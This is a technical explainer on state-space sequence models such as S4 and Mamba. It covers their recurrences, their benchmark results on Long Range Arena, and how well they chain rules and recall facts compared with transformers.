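# State-space models such as Mamba on algorithmic reasoning: carrying information far versus chaining rules

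## State-space models and what it means to chain rules

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed number of values, called its state. The items, called tokens, are words and pieces of words in a language model, or samples of sound in an audio model. The mathematics is older than deep learning, and control engineers and neuroscientists were already using it when *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, the model from which most of the current family descends. The main alternative is the transformer, the design behind most large language models, which keeps every token it has read and looks back over all of them with an operation called attention.

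Because its state never grows, an SSM needs relatively little compute to run on long inputs, and S4 became known for carrying information across thousands of steps. Reasoning also requires a model to apply a rule and then apply another rule to the result, and a design that carries information well may still do this badly. This matters in practice because several large language models now mix recurrent layers of this kind with attention, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3*.

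### The recurrence

At each step t the model updates its state h from the previous state and the new input x, and then reads an output y off the state:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

A is the transition matrix, which determines what happens to the old state. B determines how the input enters and C how the output leaves. In a working model h is a list of N numbers and A is an N-by-N table. With N = 1 every letter stands for a single number and the arithmetic fits on a line. Take A = 0.5, B = 1, C = 1, start from h₀ = 0, and feed in the inputs 8, 0, 1:

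h₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 8 = 8

h₂ = 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4

h₃ = 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3

The 8 from the first step still contributes 2 to the state at the third. Inputs last longer when A is closer to 1. At 0.99, about 37% of an input remains after a hundred steps. But the inputs cannot be recovered from the final state of 3, because 0, 4, 1 and 0, 0, 3 also end at 3, and nothing computed from the state afterwards can distinguish these histories. A larger state can separate more histories, but for any fixed size and precision, some different histories will end in the same state once the inputs are long enough.

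The update is linear in the state, so each token multiplies the old state by something and adds something. Two such updates in a row combine into a single update of the same kind. For example, halving and adding 0, then halving and adding 1, is the same as taking a quarter and adding 1, which turns 8 into 3 in one step. A computer can therefore work out the combined effect of separate stretches of text in parallel and then join the results, which makes training fast. Because updates combine this way, a layer with d numbers in its state also compresses the effect of any block of text, however long, into d² + d numbers. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove limits on these models.

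Networks stack dozens of state-space layers with nonlinear functions in between, and each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input.

### From S4 to Mamba-2

In S4 the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token. Writing out the recurrence for the third output gives

y₃ = CB x₃ + CAB x₂ + CA²B x₁

and with the numbers above this is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 3, the same answer as before. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 depend only on how long ago an input arrived. The whole computation is therefore one long convolution, a fixed list of weights that slides along the sequence, and a fast Fourier transform evaluates it at all positions at once during training. When the model generates text or sound it goes back to the recurrence and does one small update per step. S4 also starts training from a special choice of A that preserves a long history.

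A model with fixed weights cannot treat an important token differently from filler. Gu and Dao (2023) demonstrated this in *Mamba* with a task called selective copying, in which a few tokens to remember sit at random positions among tokens to ignore. A network of plain S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy. When Gu and Dao let the recurrence depend on the token, a mechanism they call selection, the otherwise identical network reached 97.0%, and the full Mamba architecture reached 99.8%.

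Selection works mainly through a step size Δ, which the layer computes afresh for each token along with B and C. In the notation of Lahoti and colleagues, the Mamba recurrence is

hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

A is diagonal with negative entries, so each number in the state has its own decay factor between 0 and 1. A large Δ pushes that factor towards 0, so the current token replaces most of the old state. A small Δ keeps the state almost unchanged, so the token has little effect. Gu and Dao show that when the state is a single number, this reduces to a gate, hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ, where the layer computes gₜ, between 0 and 1, from the token. If 5 arrives with g = 1, then 9 with g = 0, then 3 with g = 0.5, the state goes 5, 5, 4, and the 9 has no effect on it.

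The gate depends on the layer's input at that token, not on the layer's own state. This matters for reasoning because whether a rule is worth keeping often depends on the value reached so far. Making that choice takes a second layer that receives the first layer's output, so chaining tends to require more layers. Selection also makes the weights change with the text, which rules out the convolution. Gu and Dao instead train Mamba with a parallel scan, an algorithm that relies on the joining of stretches described above.

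The Mamba block has another component that sits outside the recurrence. Ahead of the state update, a short convolution replaces each token's vector with a learned weighted sum of that vector and the few just before it. Suppose the text "b = - a" takes four tokens. With a window of four, the vector at "a" can hold the entire rule, and the recurrence can then store the rule as one item. This small part may account for much of what Mamba does well. When Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, removed it from Mamba-2, performance on a set of synthetic tasks fell to the level of a much simpler linear model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, gives the formula for a variant, the Canon layer, that adds the weighted sum to the original vector instead of replacing it:

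h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here h is the vector at a token, not the recurrent state, and each coordinate has its own four weights. A Canon layer can be added to any architecture, including transformers.

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, developed for speed, simplifies the transition matrix further. The diagonal of separate decay factors becomes a single number α between 0 and 1:

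hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

The layer divides its channels into heads, typically 64 to 128 channels each, and everything in a head fades at the same rate. To keep one memory while another fades, a model must store them in different heads. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power because the core computation runs two to eight times faster and allows a state at least eight times the size of Mamba's. Since α is always positive, the update can shrink the old state but never flip its sign, which matters for tracking a changing situation.

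### Attention, linear attention and the delta rule

In a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value vector. To compute the output at a token, attention compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. If one key matches far better than the rest, the result is in effect a lookup. The model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has read, without compression, in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

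Dao and Gu estimate that generating one more token after T tokens takes on the order of T × N operations with attention and N² with an SSM. For T = 100,000 and N = 128, that is roughly 12.8 million operations against 16,000, ignoring constants. Training on a sequence takes on the order of T²N operations with attention and TN² with an SSM. The extra computation lets a transformer select the relevant earlier token after the question has arrived, while an SSM has to select what to store as it reads each token.

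Linear attention lies between the two. It drops the step that makes the weights add up to 1, and the sum of all key-value products then fits into one matrix S of fixed size, which a query can read at any time. Gated linear attention (GLA), due to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, adds a gate G that the layer computes from the current token and that fades each entry of the matrix before the new pair goes in:

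Sₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The delta rule, which gives the model DeltaNet its name, looks up the value already stored under the new key, removes it, and writes the new one in its place. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, made it practical to train at scale. If the memory holds 3 under some key and 5 arrives under the same key, plain accumulation returns 8 at the next lookup, and the delta rule at full strength returns 5. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) combines the delta rule with a gate.

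In Mamba-2, B acts as a key, C as a query and the input as a value, so the state is also a compressed store of key-value pairs. All of these models, including S4, are linear recurrent models, and researchers often test them side by side.

### The LEGO task, and why order matters

Researchers mean several different things by "chaining rules", and one small puzzle shows most of them. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, devised a task called LEGO, for Learning Equality and Group Operations. The input is a list of clauses, each of which sets a variable equal to plus or minus a number or another variable. The clauses form a single chain but appear in random order, and the model has to report the values. For example:

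c = -b; a = +1; b = -a; what is c?

The only clause with a number gives a = +1. The clause for b then gives b = -1, and the clause for c gives c = +1. A hop is one link from a name to what determines it, so the question takes three hops: c to b, b to a, and a to +1.

When the clauses are sorted as a = +1; b = -a; c = -b, a program that reads the list once only has to store the latest variable and its sign. It holds +1 after the first clause, -1 after the second and +1 after the third. In the scrambled version, c = -b arrives first, when b has no value yet, so the program has to store the clause itself. It then has to store a = +1 as well. Only when b = -a arrives can the program work out b and then c, so it has to carry out two steps at once.

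The burden grows with the length of the chain. Suppose the question always concerns the last variable, and let the program merge clauses whenever they connect (c = -b and b = -a make c = +a). With twelve clauses, the length Zhang and colleagues mostly used, a program halfway through a random ordering holds three or four unconnected pieces on average and six in the worst case. In the sorted ordering it holds one. For longer chains the number of pieces rises in proportion to the length, and a fixed-size state has to accommodate them all. (If the question may concern any variable, even the sorted list forces the program to remember every value, which adds a recall problem to the chaining problem.)

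Input order also affects measured performance. *Just read twice* (2024) gave models two sets of tokens in sequence and asked for the elements in common. Recurrent models that read in one direction were more sensitive to which set came first than versions that could also use later tokens. A model that reads the input once must store the first set, so the task is easier when the shorter set comes first. Attention does not remove the effect of order altogether. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that large language models also do better when rules appear in the order in which the argument uses them. For a transformer, though, the difficulty cannot be that the model no longer has a rule in memory.

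In the plus-and-minus version of LEGO, the value of the last variable is the product of all the signs in the list, so a model can find it by counting minus signs in any order, without following the chain. Zhang and colleagues found transformers that used the special properties of the signs to jump to the end of the chain and then filled in the rest from both ends. They also ran a version in which the operations are rearrangements of three objects, where counting doesn't help because the order of operations changes the result. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses the equivalent symmetries of a triangle, and describes the task both as composing operations and as walking along a directed graph. These two ways of treating the same task place different demands on a fixed-size memory.

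### Four kinds of chaining

The sorted list is a case of state tracking, in which updates arrive in the order they are used and the model reports the final state. The simplest example is following a light switch through "flip, leave, flip". Each update specifies the same operation whatever the current state is, so a linear recurrence with a suitable transition matrix can in principle apply it as it arrives.

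Function composition looks similar but is harder for these models. In the version that Zubić and colleagues analyse, the input gives a starting value and then one lookup table per function, in the order they are applied. Say the starting value is 2, the first table maps 1, 2, 3 to 3, 1, 2, and the second maps 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 1. The first table turns 2 into 1 and the second turns 1 into 2, so the answer is 2. An ordinary program only needs to store the current number. But the relevant entry in each table depends on that number, and the gate in a Mamba layer has no access to that layer's state.

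Chaining scattered links is a different problem, in which the input states facts in no useful order and the question comes at the end. Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 gives a simple example. Three statements give birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three more connect people, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must then complete "Bob was born in the year of", which takes two hops. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. The task DEPO, from Part 4.1, requires as many as 16 hops. The input lists the links of a permutation, and the model must name the item k links on from a given start. With k = 1, it only has to recall one stated fact. A related task, BREVO, tests breadth by having the model name everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly. In all three tasks the model must answer without writing anything down first, so all of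 the hops have to take place inside its layers. This is called latent reasoning.

Some tasks require rules that are not in the input. In Allen-Zhu's task MANO, the model receives an arithmetic expression with each operator written before its operands, such as + * a b - c d, and must compute ((a × b) + (c − d)) modulo 23, the remainder after division by 23. With a = 5, b = 6, c = 2 and d = 9, the product leaves 7, the difference leaves 16, and their sum leaves 0. The input contains only the numbers and operators, so the model must have learned the tables for adding, subtracting and multiplying modulo 23 during training and stored them in its weights. The task does not require a long memory, so a model that fails at it is not failing because its state is too small.

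These problems change when the model can write out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. In the LEGO example, it would write a = +1, b = -1, c = +1, and each new line would become part of its input. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each line into two operations, retrieving the next rule and the latest value, then applying the rule to the value. Allen-Zhu makes the same point about DEPO, where written steps would turn a k-hop question into a series of one-hop recalls. Writing out the steps makes chaining easy, but the model still has to retrieve the rules and values, which is the more worrying part for a model with a fixed-size state. Huang and colleagues study a single-layer transformer with no information about position, so the order of the clauses doesn't affect it. Order does affect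 a recurrent model, and each rule must still be readable from its state when it is needed.

It therefore matters when a model writes its steps. Zubić and colleagues distinguish steps that a model writes after the whole input has ended from steps that it writes between pieces of input. In the sorted LEGO list, a model that writes between inputs could write b = -1 as soon as b = -a arrived, and would then have that value as recent input when c = -b arrived. A model that must wait until the end has only what its state has kept. A transformer gains less from writing early, since attention can still reach every original clause after the input has ended.

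## How S4 carries a signal over thousands of steps, and why Mamba does it less well

A recurrence multiplies its old state by A at every step, so whatever it has stored shrinks or grows exponentially. When A is a matrix, each eigenvalue multiplies a particular combination of the numbers in the state. After 1,000 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves about 0.00004 of a signal, one of 0.9999 leaves about 0.90, and one of 1.01 makes the signal about 21,000 times larger. A layer that has to retain a signal for thousands of steps therefore needs eigenvalues in a narrow band just below 1.

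Training does not easily find that band, because the decay also weakens the information that training relies on. A layer's kernel is the sequence of weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on that it applies to more and more distant inputs. Gupta, Mehta and Berant (2022), in *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs*, point out that a small change to an input j steps back alters the output in proportion to the kernel's weight at distance j. If that weight is 0.00004, training gets almost no information from an error at the end of the sequence about how the layer should have handled the input at the start. A recurrence that begins with badly placed eigenvalues therefore learns long memory slowly, if at all.

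Slow decay alone preserves the total of the inputs but very little about their order. A state number with a multiplier of 0.9999 adds up its inputs with nearly equal weights, so the inputs 5, 3 leave 7.9995 and the inputs 3, 5 leave 7.9997. To recover which input arrived when, the layer needs many state numbers that fade or oscillate in different ways, and an output that combines them.

### HiPPO and the step size

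S4 starts training from a matrix that has these properties by design. It comes from HiPPO, a theory of memory that Gu and others worked out in 2020, in which the numbers in the state are coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the input so far. Roughly, one coefficient follows the general level of the signal, the next its trend, and later ones finer detail. Counting rows n and columns k from 0, the matrix that Gu and colleagues use has −(n+1) on the diagonal, −√(2n+1)·√(2k+1) below it and 0 above it. With three numbers in the state, its rows are:

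−1, 0, 0

−1.73, −2, 0

−2.24, −3.87, −3

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries −1, −2 and −3, because everything above the diagonal is 0. They are rates of decay in continuous time. The step size Δ is the amount of continuous time that one token stands for, and it turns a rate of −1 into a multiplier of about exp(−Δ) per step and a rate of −2 into about exp(−2Δ). With Δ = 0.0001 the three multipliers are 0.9999, 0.9998 and 0.9997, and even the smallest multiplier in a state of 64 numbers is about 0.994. With Δ = 0.01 the largest multiplier is 0.99, so the signal fades within a few hundred steps. S4 learns a separate Δ for each channel, so some channels can cover long stretches of input and others short ones.

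The link between Δ and time lets S4 handle a change in sampling rate. Gu and colleagues trained S4 to recognise spoken words from raw recordings of 16,000 samples, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. When they tested it on recordings at half the sampling rate, changing only Δ, it still reached 96.3%.

The starting matrix can greatly affect accuracy. In earlier work on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98%. Gu and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the model also reads pixel by pixel. When training could adjust the matrix, the model fit its training images perfectly from every starting matrix, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points, and HiPPO did best. HiPPO helped by leading training towards a solution that also worked on new images,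 rather than by giving the model more capacity to fit the data.

The remaining difficulty was computing a kernel thousands of steps long. Multiplying by A repeatedly is slow, and the usual shortcut, rewriting the matrix in diagonal form, fails numerically for HiPPO. The conversion involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), or about 2^85 for a state of 64, which is far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Gu and colleagues split the matrix into a part that converts to diagonal form safely and a simple correction, then computed the kernel through its Fourier transform. Compared with their earlier version, this cut memory for a layer with 512 channels from about 13,000 megabytes to 34 and made a training step about 30 times faster. Later models dropped the correction, and one of them, S4D, performs nearly as well as S4 with only a diagonal matrix.

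### Long Range Arena

S4 made its name on a benchmark that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, had built to compare cheaper variants of attention. It consists of six classification tasks:

- ListOps gives a nested expression of up to 2,000 symbols, such as MAX(4, 3, MIN(2, 3), 1, 0, MEDIAN(1, 5, 8, 9, 2)), and asks for its value, here 5.
- Text asks whether a film review is favourable, reading up to 4,000 characters one at a time.
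- Retrieval presents two scientific papers, 4,000 characters each, and asks whether one cites the other.
- Image asks what a small grey photograph depicts, as a sequence of 1,024 pixels.
- Pathfinder presents a drawing of 1,024 pixels and asks whether a dashed line connects two circles, with other dashed lines as distractors.
- Path-X is the same puzzle on a drawing of 128 by 128 pixels, a sequence of 16,384.

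In Path-X, a line that runs straight down the picture turns into dots 128 steps apart, so a model has to combine faint evidence over long distances. None of the eleven models that Tay and colleagues tested, including the standard transformer, did better than guessing on it. The standard transformer scored 36% on ListOps, where guessing gives 10%, and 42% on Image.

S4 averaged 80.48% over the six tasks in its first version and 86.09% after later tuning, while every transformer variant Gu and colleagues listed scored below 60%. On Path-X, the first version scored 88% and the tuned version 96%. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reports that S5, a later model without selection, averaged 87.4% and scored 98.5% on Path-X. Many researchers took these results as evidence that transformers are poor at long-range dependencies.

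That reading depended on a benchmark rule that excluded pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict its data before it learns a specific task. Tay and colleagues had set the rule so they could compare designs without pretraining's influence. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) argued that the rule produced the gap. They pretrained each model using only the task's own training sequences, teaching it to predict the next symbol or fill in hidden ones before teaching it to classify.

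With Tay and colleagues' model sizes, the transformer's average rose from about 54% to about 82%. With larger models and a more modern way of encoding position, it rose from 74.28% to 86.21%, slightly above S4's original 86.09%. S4 rose only to 86.75%. Longer training alone does not explain the improvement, which remained when Amos and colleagues gave both procedures the same amount of computation. The improvement appeared even on ListOps, where the numbers are random and a model can rarely guess a hidden one from its neighbours.

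Pretraining also made HiPPO less important. A much simpler recurrence trailed S4 by about six points, averaged over four of the tasks, when both were trained from scratch, but by about one point after pretraining. S4's pretrained kernels often did not decay the way HiPPO's do. On Text they were more local, and on Path-X they had peaks that lined up with the rows of the image. Slow decay is therefore a useful starting point for an untrained model, but pretraining can replace it with kernels better suited to the data.

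S4 kept some advantages after pretraining. On Path-X, the pretrained S4 reached 97% and the pretrained transformer 93%, and Amos and colleagues had to restrict the transformer's attention to neighbouring blocks of 4,096 pixels to keep the computation manageable. They could not run the transformer on a version with 65,536 pixels, where pretraining raised S4 from 68% to 87%. On raw speech, with models that read in one direction, the pretrained S4 scored 95% and the pretrained transformer 86%. The benchmark supports the claim that state-space models carry signals over very long inputs with little computation and learn to do so with little help, but it does not establish that transformers cannot carry signals that far.

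### What a fixed kernel can do

All these tasks mix several skills, so a score does not reveal which operation a model has mastered. Gupta and colleagues separated the operations with 13 synthetic tasks. Their main model was a diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR), which strips S4 down further:

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex multipliers, and the model has no HiPPO matrix or step size. A real multiplier between 0 and 1 can only make an old input fade, but a complex one also rotates it, so the input's contribution to the output rises and falls like a wave. Many waves of different frequencies can cancel at every delay except one. Gupta and colleagues prove that N multipliers spaced evenly around the unit circle can produce any kernel of length N. When they restricted the model to real numbers, it could not learn to shift a sequence of just 256 items.

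Eleven of the tasks are elementary manipulations. The table gives scores on nine of them for inputs of 4,096 items. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Task | What the model must output | One DLR layer | Six DLR layers | One attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | The sequence moved by fixed distances | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
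| Running sum | The scaled total so far, at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Select, fixed | Items from 32 positions that never change | 0.97 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Running maximum | The largest item so far | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | The sequence backwards | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Sort | Items ordered by distance from the first one | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Select | Items from 32 positions marked in the input | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
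| Context shift | The sequence moved by a distance stated in the input | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Best match | The value whose key best matches the current query | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

A single DLR layer performs almost perfectly on tasks that need only a few kernels. To shift a sequence by 100 places, for instance, it needs a kernel that is 1 at a delay of 100 and 0 elsewhere. Reversal is harder because every item has to move a different distance. When a model reads four items and then writes them backwards, the first item moves seven places, the second five, the third three and the fourth one place. A single layer would need as many kernels as there are items, and it fails, although six layers succeed.

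DLR fails at Context Shift for another reason. The task needs only one kernel per input, but a number at the start of the input determines which one, and DLR's weights are the same for every input. Six layers did not solve this problem, and they took nearly as long to train as one attention layer. The two versions of Select isolate the cause, since they perform the same operation and differ only in where the positions come from.

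Attention can score lower than DLR, even on tasks that depend on context. On shorter inputs of 512 items, two attention layers scored 0.97 on both Select and Best match but 0.04 on Context shift, where six DLR layers scored 0.11. Best match is close to what attention is built to compute. It is also a form of recall, which poses separate problems for a fixed-size state.

Gupta and colleagues then built harder versions of two Long Range Arena tasks, in which the model labels many positions instead of giving one answer at the end, and so gets much more feedback during training. In Pathfinder-Segmentation, the model labels every pixel by whether it lies on a main path and whether that path joins two circles. On drawings of 16,384 pixels, DLR had an F1 score, which balances missed and false labels, of 96.8 out of 100. Attention restricted to nearby blocks scored 95.2 and took 19 times as long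 per training step. DLR still scored 94.0 at 65,536 pixels and 76.3 at 262,144, lengths at which Gupta and colleagues could not run the attention model.

ListOps-SubTrees reverses the ranking. The model reads a nested expression of about 8,000 symbols and must give the value of each bracketed expression at its closing bracket. In MAX(2, 6, MEDIAN(SUM(3, 1, 6), 8, 3), 4, 5), where SUM keeps only the last digit, it should answer 0, then 3, then 6. The local attention model got 94.0% of these values right and DLR 85.7%. Most of DLR's correct answers came from shallow expressions, and it did poorly beyond two levels of nesting. Wrong inner values led to wrong outer ones, especially for SUM, where one wrong argument changes the result, and less often for MAX, where it may not.

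The same recurrence was therefore better than local attention at connecting distant pixels but worse at using one result to compute the next. The attention model's lead on the nested expressions is stronger evidence of this weakness because each symbol could attend only to its own block of 1,024 symbols and the adjacent blocks.

### Why Mamba does worse

Mamba's selection mechanism makes its weights depend on the context, instead of using fixed kernels as S4 does. Yet Mamba averages 66.59% on Long Range Arena, about 20 points below S4, and reaches only 67% on Path-X. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, attribute the lower scores to this design, which they say makes the model less expressive, gives it an unsuitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some kinds of solution over others) and makes training unstable.

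The loss of expressiveness comes from sharing. In S4D every channel has its own B and C, so a layer with 128 channels can apply 128 different kernels. In Mamba the channels share these matrices. Yu and Erichson analyse a single layer whose step sizes are fixed and whose last input is 1. Mamba computes B from the input and then multiplies it by the input again, so the inputs enter squared, and every channel ends up with a multiple of the same number:

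F = w₁u₁² + w₂u₂² + … + w_L u_L²

With three inputs and all weights equal to 1, the sequences (0.6, 0.8, 1) and (1, 0, 1) both give F = 2, so nothing that reads only this layer's final output can distinguish them. Other weights give the same F to other pairs of sequences, and adding channels produces more multiples of F without adding information. Yu and Erichson prove that a single S4D layer with enough channels can approximate any continuous function of its input sequence, while a single Mamba layer of this kind cannot.

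They caution that this does not rule out complex tasks for real Mamba models, which stack many layers and let the step size vary. Two experiments suggest that sharing matrices across channels still hurts performance. In the first, a one-layer model had to recover the strengths of ten waves from their sum. Widening the Mamba layer barely helped, even with variable step sizes, while widening the S4D layer helped a great deal. In the second, Yu and Erichson made S4D share its matrices as Mamba does, and its accuracy on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 fell from about 88% to below 80%.

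Inductive bias here means what a layer tends to forget. In S4D, how much each position influences the output doesn't depend on the input. In Mamba it does, and Yu and Erichson prove what happens as one token's vector grows larger. Depending on the vector's direction, either the step size Δ becomes large and the influence of everything before the token vanishes exponentially, or Δ becomes tiny and the token's own influence vanishes. In their test, a model had to report the size of the first number in a sequence after a run of zeros and one last, irrelevant vector. Mamba failed when the first number was small and the last vector was large, because the last vector erased the first number from memory. S4D was unaffected. Mamba models normally rescale their inputs between layers, which reduces the effect.

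*Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same mechanism can be useful. How strongly a Mamba layer still responds to an old input depends on exp(−λ × the sum of all later step sizes), where λ is the decay rate of a given number in the layer's state. If λ = 1, about 0.90 of the signal remains after 1,000 tokens with a step size of 0.0001 each, but only about 0.00005 remains if each step size is 0.01. A single token with a step size of 10 causes the same loss as 1,000 tokens at 0.01. A layer can therefore almost stop the decay by giving filler tokens tiny step sizes, but one wrongly large step size can erase almost all of the signal.

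Whether Mamba can recognise filler depends on the task. Huang, Sarabia and their co-authors asked small models to return the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. The model with Mamba's recurrence solved this perfectly when each token included its position, but got 8% without positions, because nothing marked the fifth token. S4D got 8% to 9% either way. In ordinary text, a model can recognise many words as unimportant from the words themselves. Yu and Erichson argue that flattened images lack such clues, since there is little reason for pixels of a certain colour to matter far more than others.

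The remaining cause is unstable training. On Long Range Arena, a single update sometimes reduced an accurate Mamba model to random guessing. Yu and Erichson compare how strongly the outputs of S4D and Mamba react to the parameter that sets the step size. In S4D the inputs contribute with both signs and largely cancel, so for L inputs of typical size 1 the total is on the order of √L. In Mamba the inputs are squared, so every contribution is positive and the total grows in proportion to L. The ratio of Mamba's total to S4D's therefore grows like √L, and is about four times larger at Path-X's 16,384 steps than at 1,024. The proof covers a simplified layer with one channel, at a point where the step size does not yet depend on the token. In a small experiment, a Mamba layer's loss jumped up and down, but it became much steadier when Yu and Erichson froze the step-size parameters.

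### The block-biased repair

Yu and Erichson's repair, B₂S₆, keeps selection but makes it less drastic. It divides the channels into blocks, as Mamba-2 does with its heads, and each block computes its own step size, B and C from its own part of the input. It also adds to B a learned term that varies by channel and does not depend on the input. Yu and Erichson prove that either change alone restores the ability to approximate any continuous function in the single-layer setting. With several blocks, a large input that makes one block forget will probably make another retain its memory. If eight blocks start with independent random weights, they all react in the same direction to a given token less than 1% of the time. Yu and Erichson also lower the learning rate of the step-size parameters to stabilize training.

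Yu and Erichson tested the parts separately on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10. One block without the extra term gave 71.8%, one block with it 81.6%, eight blocks without it 81.5%, and eight blocks with it 87.2%. All of these models used complex numbers, as S4 does and the original Mamba does not. When they switched the best version to real numbers, its accuracy fell to 53.8%. This is a larger drop than from removing either of the other changes, and it agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found for their real-valued model. None of the three theorems about Mamba's weaknesses covers this difference, so part of the improvement probably comes from something other than the three named causes.

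The table compares percent accuracy on Long Range Arena. The pretrained transformer is the larger one that Amos and colleagues trained, and the other models started from random weights.

| Task | Transformer, 2020 | Transformer, pretrained | S4 | Mamba | B₂S₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 38.02 | 63.85 |
| Text | 64.27 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 82.98 | 88.32 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 72.14 | 91.44 |
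| Image | 42.44 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 69.82 | 88.81 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 69.26 | 95.93 |
| Path-X | about 50 (guessing) | 92.98 | 96.35 | 67.32 | 97.90 |
| Average | 53.66 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 66.59 | 87.71 |

The repair recovers everything Mamba had lost to S4, but it does not put selective models ahead of the rest, because Yu and Erichson's longer list includes models without selection that average up to 88.26%. In a preliminary test on a sample of English text, B₂S₆ predicted words about as well as Mamba, so the changes do not appear to harm language modelling at that small scale. Amos and colleagues objected that transformers had been trained from random weights, and the same objection applies to Mamba. Pretraining on the task data might have closed some of the gap without any change to the design.

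Scores on ListOps are well below those on the other tasks in every column except the first, where Image is nearly as low. The five other tasks require a model to gather evidence from across the input, and both the repair and pretraining raise scores on them to between 86% and 98%. ListOps also requires the model to work out inner values before it can use them, and no model in the table scores above 64% on it.

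## Retrieving one fact from a fixed-size state

At every hop in a chain of facts, a model has to retrieve a fact. To get the value of c from c = -b, for example, it has to retrieve the fact about b from the input. This retrieval can fail even in a one-link chain, so it needs a separate test.

The standard test is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. The input lists κ key-value pairs, then repeats the keys in shuffled order among filler tokens. At each repeated key, the model has to produce the matching value. After "Ann 1987 Bob 1962 1975 Bob", where 1975 is filler, it should answer 1962. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task because earlier tests, which asked one question at a fixed position and used a small vocabulary, were too easy. Models that solved them perfectly still recalled poorly in ordinary text.

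### Writing, protecting and reading a pair

In their analysis of Mamba's selection mechanism, Huang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that lets a single Mamba layer solve MQAR exactly. Each token's vector has one coordinate for every key and one for every possible value. A key's vector has a 2 in its own coordinate, and a value's vector has a 1 in its own. The layer's state is a table with one column per key.

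The short convolution first adds the previous token's vector to twice the current one, subtracts 1 from every coordinate and replaces negative results with 0:

x̂ₜ = max(0, xₜ₋₁ + 2xₜ − 1)

The recurrence then uses the key part of x̂ as B, which selects the column to write to, and adds x̂ to that column. It uses the same key part as C, which selects the column to read.

| Token | Vector after the convolution | What the layer adds to the state |
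|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann: 3 | Column Ann: 9 at Ann |
| 1987 | Ann: 1, 1987: 1 | Column Ann: 1 at Ann, 1 at 1987 |
| Bob | Bob: 3 | Column Bob: 9 at Bob |
| 1962 | Bob: 1, 1962: 1 | Column Bob: 1 at Bob, 1 at 1962 |
| 1975 (filler) | 1975: 1 | Nothing |
| Bob (question) | Bob: 3 | Column Bob: 9 at Bob |

At the token 1987, the convolved vector contains both Ann and 1987, so the layer can store the year in Ann's column. The weights also keep a year from being stored under the wrong person. When the token Bob comes just after 1987, the old year contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

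The filler token 1975 does not follow a key, so B is zero and the layer writes nothing. The decay is also off, so each step multiplies the old state by 1 and the stored pairs stay unchanged. When the question arrives, C selects Bob's column with a weight of 3. That column holds 19 at Bob and 1 at 1962. The output layer ignores the key coordinates, so 1962 scores 3 and every other year scores 0.

A layer has to learn during training to keep its state from decaying, and it can do this by using tiny step sizes on filler tokens. Huang and colleagues looked for this in models they had trained to return the n-th token of a sequence. In Mamba models that received the position of each token, the factor multiplying the old state was mostly near 0 before the n-th token and mostly near 1 from then on. S4D had to retain everything because its factors cannot change with the input.

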